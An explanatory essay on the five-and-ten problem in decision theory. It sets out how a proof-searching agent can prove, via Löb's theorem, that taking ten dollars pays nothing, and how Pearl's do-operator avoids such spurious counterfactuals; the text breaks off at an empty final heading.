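# The five-and-ten problem, spurious counterfactuals and the do-operator

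## The choice between five and ten dollars for an agent that knows its own program

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about money, so it should take the ten. But suppose the agent is a deterministic program that can read its own source code and uses formal proofs to work out what each act would bring. It can then prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and take the five because of that proof. The proof contains no mistake, and the sentence it proves is true in formal logic's sense of "if".

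The problem belongs to agent foundations, a small field that studies what rational choice means for a program running inside the world it reasons about. Much of the literature is technical notes and forum posts, many by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

### The agent program and the world program

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state the problem with two short programs. The agent program, A, takes no input and returns 5 or 10. The world program, U, computes the payoff in dollars:

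```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5
```

U runs A and returns whatever number A returns. A spends a long but fixed time searching for proofs about A() and U(), then returns a number that depends on what it finds. Neither program uses randomness.

To reason about U, A needs the text of U, and since U contains A, it needs its own text too. A program cannot simply hold its full text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to contain itself, without end. Programmers solve this with a trick called quining. They start with a template, which is the whole text of the program except for one quotation, with a gap where that quotation belongs. The missing quotation is the template itself, in quotation marks, and one of the program's instructions is to fill the gap in the quoted template with a quotation of the template. Carrying out that instruction produces the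 program's complete text, which the program can then print, run or search for theorems about. Two programs can rebuild each other's text in the same way, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, cite a fixed-point theorem of the logician Hartley Rogers as one way to do it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes CliqueBot, a simple program that needs its own text because it cooperates in a two-person game exactly when the other player's source code matches its own byte for byte.

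Self-reference of this kind makes the agent's action a matter of arithmetic. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that "A()=10" is a formula in the language of arithmetic which states that this particular program halts and returns 10. A run that halts is a finite list of steps, and Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, can verify each step. So if A returns 5, Peano arithmetic proves A()=5 and refutes A()=10. Like the thousandth digit of pi, A's output is fixed whether or not anyone has computed it, and no one, including A, is free to set it.

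A does not necessarily find this proof before it acts. A step-by-step record of A's run includes the entire proof search, so the search must end before it could reach such a record. But a proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run, and the agent that takes the five does so because it finds a short proof based on Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

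This difficulty does not arise in most theories of choice, because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this separation with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses as input and returns pixels. Alexei can consider every sequence of presses, work out the score for each and pick the best, and nothing in the game depends on how his brain works. In symbols, he computes arg max f(a), the act a that maximizes the function f. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, has the same structure. AIXI is uncertain which program generates its observations and rewards, but every candidate program accepts AIXI's acts as input.

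For Alexei the choice between the two bills is trivial, because f(5)=5 and f(10)=10, so he takes the ten. Emmy, the other character in the survey, is an embedded agent: she is part of the world she reasons about and can reason about herself as one more object in it. She has no f, because the world program U accepts no input. Like A, U is a closed computation with a single value, and nothing in the text of either program corresponds to the phrase "the value of U if A returned something else".

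One could turn U into a function by replacing its call to A with a blank, then fill the blank first with 5 and then with 10. This gives the right answer for the two bills. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) described an early proof-searching agent, and a commenter there asked what the proofs add to this simpler method. The reply was that they add little, except when the world also calls a second program that provably returns the same value as the first. An agent that searches for proofs can discover that connection, whereas filling in the blank leaves the second program's output unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world change along with the act. The same decision arises with the do-operator, the tool from causal modelling that sets a variable directly.

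### Three meanings of "if I take the ten"

To compare the bills, the agent needs to know what follows if it takes each one. The word "if" has at least three meanings that might work here. They give different results for acts the agent does not take, so suppose that A returns 5.

Classical logic uses the material conditional: "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise. With A()=5, the sentence "if A()=10 then U()=10" is therefore true, but so are "if A()=10 then U()=0" and "if A()=10 then U()=1,000,000". A conditional that is true only because the agent does not take the act in question is a spurious conditional, often called a "spurious counterfactual" in the literature. Its truth gives the agent no reason to avoid the act. But a program that searches only for valid proofs cannot distinguish it from "if A()=10 then U()=10", which correctly describes the result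 of taking the ten dollars.

Probability offers a different reading. Evidential decision theory values an act by the payoff to expect given the information that one has taken it, and it has current users: Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build embedded agents that predict their own acts along with everything else and choose in this evidential way. For the ten-dollar bill the formula is

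P(U=10 | A=10) = P(U=10 and A=10) / P(A=10)

An agent that knows it will take the five assigns P(A=10)=0. The event in the numerator of the conditional probability formula requires A=10, so its probability is also 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The expected value of taking the ten is therefore undefined, and the agent cannot compare it with the five dollars.

Perhaps no real agent should be that certain. A little doubt makes the fraction computable, but Soares and Fallenstein explain why the result may still be useless. They describe an agent that is almost sure to take a poor act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware. If it learns that it took the best act, it should conclude that it is damaged, and it would pay a good deal for a reset. Similarly, if an agent takes the ten only when damaged, and damaged agents drop the money nine times out of ten, the conditional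 expectation for taking the ten is one dollar. This figure is correct for agents struck by cosmic rays, but it is the wrong one to use when deciding which bill to pick up.

People ordinarily mean the subjunctive conditional "if the agent took the ten, it would get ten dollars." This is true even of an agent that takes the five, and the agent needs this reading. Philosophers commonly evaluate such a conditional by considering possible situations that differ from the actual one just enough to make the "if" part true. No such situation exists for an A that takes the five, because A()=10 contradicts arithmetic given the program's text. The conditional is therefore a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part could not have been true.

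Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* explains that orthodox semantics makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. Whales are mammals by nature and could not have been fish, so on this view it is true both that if whales were fish they would behave differently and that if whales were fish they would behave just as they do. If A cannot return 10, the same rule makes it true both that if A returned 10 then U would return 10 and that if A returned 10 then U would return 0. Like the material conditional, the standard subjunctive therefore fails to distinguish between these outcomes.

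The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the supposition has to be impossible. In functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses by asking what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. In a 2018 discussion of the theory, Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other act. Such agents exist, or could exist, so this supposition is contingent. It also gives the right answer for the two bills, since any program that returns 10 in A's place collects ten dollars. But it has the agent imagine a different program in A's place, and in harder cases one would have to say which of the many programs that return 10 that should be.

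### From numbered acts to the two bills

A forerunner of the problem appears in a 2009 exchange between Gary Drescher and Yudkowsky. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) takes up an example in which acts are numbered and each is worth its number. After valuing act 7 at 7, the agent considers act 6. It reasons that, since it is a maximiser and knows of an act worth 7, act 6 must be worth at least 7 if it chooses it. But act 6 is worth only 6. LessWrong's page *5 and 10* gives the same argument with money: a money-maximiser that supposes it takes the five dollars concludes that five dollars must be more than ten. Yudkowsky responded by separating two kinds of "if". Someone who learns that a maximiser chose act 6 has evidence that act 6 was the better one, but the maximiser, while still choosing, should not reason from its choice back to the values that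 are supposed to determine it.

That same year Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked which string a program should output, given its own source code and a string holding all its memories and sensory data. Slepnev's agent of August 2010 was an algorithm for answering this question. The agent and the world are both deterministic Python functions, and the agent can read both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". Then it picks the largest u it has found and returns the a that goes with it.

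Nearly all of these statements have a false first half, and Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent proved that it would not take some action. It could then prove that the action pays any sum, so it would take that action, and it would have disproved a true statement. This cannot happen if arithmetic is consistent. The argument also rules out a second story on the LessWrong page, in which the agent proves that it will never take the five, infers that the five would pay a fortune, and takes it.

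The argument establishes that the agent receives the sum it settles on, but not that its statements about the other acts are a reliable guide to what those acts would bring. A commenter under the post illustrated this with an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, in a world that pays 1000 for act 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent assigns 99 per cent to "act 1 pays 1" and 99 per cent to "act 2 pays 5", so it chooses act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true as material conditionals. The agent would have discovered an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate keeps it from taking the act that would reveal the error.

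Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with the first warning that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post. Slepnev then turned the warning into a working example, in which an agent acts on any valid proof about which act is best, and a program gives it a valid proof in favour of the act worth 5 even though the other act is worth 10.

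Fallenstein's own note came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It compares Slepnev's design with a rule that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed that year for "tiling agents", which can trust successors built on the same pattern. Under the rule, an agent may take an act only after proving that if it takes the act, it achieves its goal. Since the agent does take that act, the "if" part is true and the conditional cannot be spurious. An agent that follows the rule with the goal of getting at least seven dollars therefore avoids the problem. The problem returns when an agent compares acts, as in Fallenstein's example of an agent that takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more. If it proves that taking the ten pays one dollar, it takes the five, which makes the theorem about the ten vacuously true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this design.

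### Why so easy a choice matters

No person takes the five for reasons like these. Demski and Garrabrant treat that as part of the puzzle, because real agents manage to take the ten, but nobody can yet write down the reasoning that would lead an agent with full knowledge of itself to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. Since the procedure will select exactly one act, they ask which acts it could have taken, and what the world would be like if a deterministic part of it did something else.

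A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* takes a more deflationary view. They argue that spurious conditionals arise because people use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" so they can keep using proof-based systems, and that the limits of this approach should surprise no one. This seems right as a diagnosis of the proof-searching agent, but a program can't use the counterfactual "if" until someone specifies how to compute it from the program's own text.

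An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows how little a program's text alone provides. Three policies, High, Med and Low, yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not return Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, it gets 3. A procedure that ranks policies by such proofs may therefore name Med as the best one available. High looks like the right answer, provided the question makes sense for a program this simple. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that it does, and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would also count as an agent. There is no such doubt in the five-and-ten problem, where taking the ten would bring ten dollars. An account of what a known program could have done has to give that answer even for a program that returns 5.

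## How the agent proves that taking ten dollars pays nothing

The argument that leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the five is short enough to write out in full. Their agent spends "some time" searching for proofs. To make that precise, let it check every proof of up to k characters:

```
A():
    check every proof of at most k characters for a sentence of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),   x, y in {0, 5, 10}
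    if any proof has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The arrow is the material conditional, and U is the same world program as before, which returns whatever A returns. A takes the ten by default and takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. This looks safe because the five pays less.

Now let P be the sentence with x=5 and y=0, writing A=5 for A()=5:

(A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0)

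U returns 10 whenever A does, so "A=10 → U=0" is true only if A does not return 10. P is therefore true exactly when A takes the five, so for these two programs, proving P is equivalent to proving that A takes the five.

### From "P is provable" to P

Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument about the two programs. Let □P mean "P has a proof of at most k characters".

1. Suppose □P.
2. A checks every proof of that length, so it finds the proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
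3. U returns 5 when A does, so A=5 → U=5.
4. A program returns only one value, so A=10 is false.
5. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so A=10 → U=0. Here the false antecedent does the work.
6. Lines 3 and 5 together give P.
7. Therefore □P → P.

Line 5 does not use the text of U. The zero appears in that line only because P contains it, and it matters only because A compares it with five.

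So far the argument has shown only that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this implication can also prove P.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Surprisingly, this means that a consistent system of this kind can't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, though it seems that a reliable system should be able to. Levine mentions the special case where P is 0=1. "If 0=1 is provable, then 0=1" amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, so by Löb's theorem, a system that proved this claim about itself would also prove 0=1. Therefore no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

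The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same sort of self-reference as quining to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. The proof of S can also be checked in arithmetic, so "S is provable" is itself provable. Together these give a proof of P, and by the theorem's hypothesis, if P is provable, then P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is what S states. The argument has therefore proved S, so S is provable and P follows.

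Arithmetic can prove that if P is provable, then P is true, which it can't do for most sentences. It can do this for P because A returns 5 when it finds a proof of P, and returning 5 makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. If A's search is long enough to find the proof, A returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable, meaning that the agent cannot get rid of it by learning or thinking more. The agent's reasoning contains no false step to find. More thought makes the outcome worse, since an agent that stops searching early enough takes the ten by default.

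### How long the search must be

The usual form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but A checks only proofs of up to k characters. If no proof of P is that short, A finds none and returns 10, and P is false. The derivation therefore needs a version of the theorem that takes proof length into account.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The number k appears in A's program, so P is a different sentence for each k, written P(k) here. Suppose the proof system proves, in a single argument that covers every k, that if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves P(k) for every k above k̂. The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough, and how fast depends on how many more characters it takes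 to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof down. Critch expects this overhead to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow the logarithm of k.

A's search limit is k, which easily meets this condition. The seven lines above assume nothing about the size of k, so the same argument works for every k. P(k) is therefore a theorem for every k above the threshold, and A takes the five.

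The logarithm appears because a proof about A has to mention k, and the system writes k in binary, which takes few digits. Raising k from a million characters to a billion adds about ten digits to each mention of k but allows proofs a thousand times longer, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

Critch developed the theorem for a case with a better outcome. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, they cooperate if k is large. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and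 all of them got it wrong at first. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates. From this conditional, Löb's theorem yields a proof that both cooperate. A's poor choice is therefore not a fault of the theorem, which applies to whatever sentence the programs are set up to make true once they find a proof of it, whether that sentence describes cooperation or a loss of five dollars.

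*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised programs of this kind in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some of the results depend on open questions about proof length, and the checked theorems for those results state that dependence.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine lists finding an explicit value for one particular proof system as an open problem. A solution would first have to show that the system itself can verify the growth condition in Critch's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant's remark that the agent always takes the five if it searches long enough therefore applies to sufficiently large k, and nobody yet knows whether that means thousands of characters or vastly more.

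### "If I take the five, I get ten dollars"

Three of the pairs that A looks for have x greater than y: (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). Both pairs with x=10 contain the conditional A=5 → U=10, "if I take the five, I get ten dollars". This conditional might seem as dangerous as P, since it would also lead the agent to take the five.

As long as arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, A cannot find a proof of either pair with x=10. If it did, A and U would both return 5, so A=5 → U=10 would have a true "if" part and a false "then" part, and arithmetic would have proved a false sentence. P is the only sentence that can lead A to take the five.

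The conditional can still be a theorem about other agents. One example is a program whose only instruction is to return 10. Arithmetic proves that this program does not return 5, so it proves both A=5 → U=10 and A=5 → U=0, "if I take the five, I get nothing". These theorems don't affect what the program returns, because it doesn't use them. But no sound agent can prove "if I take the five, I get ten dollars" and take the five because of it.

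Slepnev's argument that his 2010 agent receives the sum it settles on depends on the same fact. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* wondered why the agent could not follow that argument itself. It would then conclude that it will take the better act, prove that it will not take the other one, and so bring back the spurious conditionals. The reader later worked out that the agent cannot follow the argument because it assumes that arithmetic is consistent, which the agent's proof system cannot prove.

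What an agent's act does to each spurious conditional depends on which act the conditional favours:

| Spurious conditional | Act the agent takes because of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A=10 → U=0 | five | true, because A=10 is now false |
| A=5 → U=10 | five | false, because U returns 5 |
| A=5 → U=0 | ten | true, because A=5 is now false |

Soundness therefore keeps the agent from taking an action because of a proof that it pays more than it does. But if the agent avoids an action because of a proof that it pays less than it would, the proved conditional is true simply because the agent never takes the action.

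### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having their agent treat the two bills differently. A proof can only make it switch from taking the ten to taking the five. They suggest a fairer agent that looks for any proof about what the actions pay and takes the action that pays more. What this agent does depends on which proofs it finds first.

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how a simplified agent proves that taking ten dollars pays nothing. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence, so the length of proofs doesn't matter. For each act, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first payoff u for which Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this act, I get u". After doing this for every act, it takes the one with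 the highest stored payoff.

If arithmetic proves that the agent will not take some act, it also proves every conditional about that act, and the agent stores the first payoff on that act's list. Otherwise the agent stores the true payoff. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry of each list.

In the case of the two bills, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the ten. There are nine combinations of first entries, and the agent takes the five in the two where the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5 or 10. If arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the ten, the agent stores 0 for the ten and at least 5 for the five, so it takes the five. So if "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the statement is provable.

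When both lists start with 0, the agent correctly takes the ten, but its reasoning includes a spurious counterfactual. Suppose arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the five. The agent then stores 0 for the five and takes the ten, even if the stored payoff for the ten is also 0. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic does prove this time that the agent does not take the five. The agent ends up with the correct payoff for the ten and the spurious "if I take the five, I get nothing".

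Benson-Tilsen also proved that only one kind of list guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are, and every list of that kind starts with the highest possible payoff. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that searches this way, from the best outcome down. As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, a proof that it would not take some act does no harm. The agent would either take that act, which is impossible in a sound system, or take another that it had proved to bring the best outcome. It considers inflated payoffs first, where they are harmless, and stops before it reaches deflated ones. But this protects only an agent that reasons about itself. When the same procedure judges a different program, such as the one that always returns Low, it can still name the wrong act as best.

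### Slepnev's supplied proof

Slepnev's example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* leaves the search to a separate program. The agent receives a finished proof as input and only has to check it:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A(proof):
    if the proof is valid and shows, for some act a and payoff u, that
        A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and   A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u,
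        return a
    otherwise, choose by some other method
```

Q is the program that produces the proof. Slepnev needs it because a proof about A's response to that same proof would otherwise have to contain its own full text. With Q, the proof can refer to itself as "the output of Q".

The condition that A checks seems strict, since the proof has to establish what act a yields and that no other act yields more. Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5", which misdescribes the situation, since any other act yields 10. Slepnev has Q search through all possible proofs and return the first proof of X it finds.

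Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it and passes it to A. A confirms that it is valid and returns 1, so U returns 5. Then "A(Q())=1 → U()=5" is true because both its parts are true, and "A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5" is true because its "if" part is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This reasoning can be carried out in arithmetic, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. Q therefore halts with a proof, and A takes the act worth 5 instead of the one worth 10. The ordinary form of the theorem is enough because Q's search has no length limit.

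A checks the proof correctly, and every sentence in it is true. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov traced the problem to how Q selects proofs, since Q skips every non-spurious proof and stops only when it finds a spurious one, which A then acts on. Anyone who controls which valid proofs such an agent receives can control its actions.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) generalises the point to any agent that obeys proofs about its own acts. If a proof that the agent will take a given act would lead it to take that act, then by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and this holds for any act. The paper adds that it makes no difference whether an adversary presents the proof or the agent thinks of it. This argument is incomplete for an agent that searches for proofs itself. As Benson-Tilsen points out, the same reasoning would then prove both that the agent takes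 the five and that it takes the ten, which is a contradiction. Such an agent can obey only the first proof it finds, so its search order determines which of the two arguments succeeds.

### Short spurious proofs and long honest ones

Slepnev's Q is malicious by design, but he worried that a programmer could build something like it by accident. Suppose the branch of U that returns 10 first runs a long computation. A non-spurious proof that act 2 is best has to follow this computation to its end. The spurious proof in favour of act 1 only needs to show that the agent doesn't take that branch, so its length stays about the same. If a programmer reasonably makes the search start with acts likely to have short proofs, the search may reach the spurious proof first.

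Demski and Garrabrant make the same observation about their fairer agent. With the original U, an agent that tries short proofs first takes the ten, because the genuine proof follows directly from two lines of U. Replacing U with a provably equivalent program that is harder to predict lengthens the genuine proof but barely changes the length of the spurious one.

In this worked example, the agent is supplied with the misleading proof. An agent could plausibly find one by accident too, but it is less clear how often this would happen. A commenter asked Slepnev whether one could write a U that misleads an agent which lists proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one, with no Q to choose for it. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter tried several constructions. Slepnev objected to one of them because the agent might find a different proof earlier, so "if this is provable, then it is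 true" no longer follows from reading the programs.

Slepnev also considers a version in which the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Act 1, worth 5, is now the best act, but the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, which does not involve the long branch. It would have made the same choice if that branch had returned a million. An agent's good results are therefore weak evidence that its conditionals are right.

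Proof length might still help to tell the two kinds of conditional apart. Scott Garrabrant had informally conjectured that if an assumption leads to one outcome by a short proof and to the opposite outcome only by much longer ones, the short proof shows what would really happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which the conjecture fails. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds a proof that act 1 pays 10.

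Suppose this agent takes act 1. Then its search succeeded, and arithmetic can verify that success. Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes act 1 and receives 10. This happens only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic has proved its own consistency. Any system that does this is inconsistent, so act 1 pays 0. This argument validly proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0", although anyone who trusts arithmetic would expect it to get 10. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, the length of the spurious proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while every proof that act 1 pays 10 is longer than n.

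### The objection that the agent is badly written

One objection is that the programmer should just write a better agent. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes this objection precise by challenging the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the five". If the agent stops at the first proof that shows which bill is better, it may find a non-spurious proof before it reaches P. To rule this out, it would have to know that no rival proof comes earlier, which it cannot prove. If the agent instead ignores everything except P, the programmer has built an agent that can never choose the ten on the basis of a proof, so it is no surprise that it takes the five.

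This complaint does not break the derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent as they wrote it. That agent does not stop when it proves that the ten pays more, and it does not need P specifically, since any proof that the five pays more would do. The complaint is correct for agents that do stop early, so not every agent that searches for proofs has the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen marks the same steps as working only if the agent knows its search order.

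The agent's design is harder to dismiss as a mere mistake. Fallenstein calls agents with a default act of this kind "meliorizers" and considers them more realistic than agents that look for the best act, because a real agent will rarely be able to prove that no other act is better than the one it chooses. Making the agent unsure of its situation doesn't help much. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 per cent certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

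An agent can avoid acting on a falsely low payoff by searching for proofs from the best payoff down, or by following a rule that forces it to take any act it has proved it will not take. But neither method explains what distinguishes "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" from the spurious "if I take the ten, I get nothing" when the agent in fact takes the five.

*A Counterexample* comes closest to stating the difference. Its spurious proof goes from the act back to the proof search that must have produced it, and then to the consistency of arithmetic. That is a legitimate inference from an effect to its cause, but someone asking what an act would cause wants to reason only from the act to its effects. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows into the act enforces this.

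## What the do-operator computes in the five-and-ten problem

The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, cuts those arrows. It distinguishes learning that something happened from making it happen. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 1994) gives the example of a barometer. Seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm, but forcing it down is not. Conditioning on the reading alone gives the same forecast in both cases, so telling them apart requires a model of what normally moves the needle.

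### The graph from source code to act to payoff

In a structural causal model, exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has a structural equation, a rule that determines its value from its direct causes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) puts all randomness in the exogenous variables, so once these have values, the equations determine the rest. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops.

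A structural equation runs in only one direction, so Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes it with ":=", the assignment sign in many programming languages. "U := A" means that the act determines the payoff. If a stranger handed the agent ten dollars, the payoff would change but the act would not.

Three variables are enough for the two bills: the agent's source code S, its act A and its payoff U. So far A and U have named two programs, and here they name the values that those programs return. Let s5 be the text of a program that returns 5, such as Demski and Garrabrant's agent with a long enough proof search. The model is:

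```
S := s5                        (exogenous)
A := the output of running S
U := A
```

The graph is S → A → U. The equations have only one solution, A=5 and U=5, so they determine the act, just as arithmetic does.

The operation do(A=10) deletes the equation for A, sets A to 10 and leaves the other equations alone:

```
S := s5
A := 10
U := A
```

The intervention do(A=10) gives U=10 and do(A=5) gives U=5, so an agent that compares the two results takes the ten. In the model altered by do(A=10), the code is still s5, a program that returns 5, but the act is 10. The original model rules out that combination, but the altered model allows it because it no longer contains an equation linking the act to the code.

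The other equations stay the same by convention. Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism that stays constant unless something specifically alters it, and a simple action overrides only one. In the five-and-ten problem, this assumes that a ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars however the agent came to take it.

### The same calculation with probabilities

If some of the variables are uncertain, the probability of a full set of values is a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

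P(s, a, u) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(u | a)

The do-operator removes the factor for the act:

P(s, u | do(A=a)) = P(s) · P(u | a)

In a larger graph, the do-operator multiplies the factors of all variables except A and gives probability zero to any set of values that conflicts with A=a. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this formula to define a causal Bayesian network, the probabilistic version of a causal graph. For the agent that takes the five, P(s5)=1 and P(U=10 | A=10)=1, so under do(A=10) it is certain to receive ten dollars.

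The missing factor, P(A=10 | s5), equals zero. Pearl also writes the formula as a quotient, dividing the original joint probability by this factor. For this agent the quotient is 0/0, the same result that made the conditional probability useless. The product form avoids the division but requires a value for P(U=10 | A=10), which can't be estimated from the agent's behaviour because the agent never takes the ten. The value comes from the equation U := A, which assigns a payoff to every act, including those that never occur.

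Pearl also describes the operation using only ordinary conditioning. He adds an extra direct cause of A, called F, which is normally idle. When F is idle, A follows its usual equation, but when F is do(10), A is 10 regardless of the code. Conditioning on F=do(10) gives the same answer as the product formula, for any positive prior probability of F=do(10). The agent is in effect computing what it would receive if an outside force made it take the ten.

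The do-operator also corrects the expected payoff of one dollar for taking the ten, in the case of the agent that takes it only when damaged by cosmic rays. Suppose one agent in a thousand is damaged, and the causal graph has arrows from damage to both the act and the payoff. do(A=10) cuts the arrow from damage to the act and leaves the probability of damage at 0.001. The expected payoff is then 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1 = 9.991 dollars.

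### Where the proof by Löb's theorem stops

The agent took the five because it proved P, whose second half is "A=10 → U=0". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* writes the vacuous step in that proof as a single formula:

A=5 → (A=10 → U=0)

The formula also holds in the altered model, since A cannot have two values at once. But deriving "A=10 → U=0" from it also requires A=5, which came from running the code, and do(A=10) has deleted the equation that makes the act equal to the code's output. In the altered model A=10 is true, so "A=10 → U=0" is not vacuously true. It is false, because U := A gives a payoff of 10.

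Suppose a programmer rewrites the agent to look for proofs about interventions instead. The sentence that would mislead it, P\*, is now "do(A=5) gives U=5, and do(A=10) gives U=0". If the agent found a proof of P\*, it would return 5, as before. But returning 5 would no longer make P\* true, because the second half of P\* is about a model in which the agent's output has no effect on the act, and a short calculation refutes it.

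To apply Löb's theorem, one would have to prove "if P\* is provable, then P\*". Since arithmetic refutes P\*, this would amount to proving that P\* has no proof, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove about itself. The same obstacle rules out the version for proofs of limited length, which requires a single argument that covers every length. If arithmetic is consistent, the rewritten agent finds no proof that the five pays more, and it takes the ten.

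The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes nearly the same fix in code. Its world program takes an agent as input. A function called CounterfactuallyDoing makes a copy of the agent that returns a fixed action in the present situation and otherwise behaves like the original. The agent then looks for proofs of what a copy that returns 5 and a copy that returns 10 would each earn. Because each copy's action is a constant, the proofs are simple and the circular reasoning doesn't arise. A commenter agreed that this works and called the operation essentially a causal do-operator.

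The post also acknowledges a drawback when players can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. It will not cooperate with a constant program, so the agent finds that the opponent defects against both copies, and the agent defects too.

Surgery also gives the intuitive answer in the world where act 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. One can draw consistency as a variable with arrows to the agent's proof search and to the payoff. Setting the act to 1 cuts the arrow from the search to the act, so consistency keeps its value and act 1 pays 10. But these arrows stand for logical dependence, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* notes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of cutting an arrow.

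For an agent that takes the five, the three ways of reading "if" give these payoffs:

| Reading of "if" | If it takes the five | If it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 5 | any amount, since every such conditional is true |
| Conditional probability | 5 | undefined (0/0) |
| do-operator | 5 | 10 |

They agree about taking the five because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. They differ only about the act the agent does not take.

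The LessWrong post *Decision theory* recommends Pearl's surgery for computing what "would" happen, but acknowledges that it skips the step of translating an English "if" into a list of variables to set.

### Causal decision theory and the empty decision node

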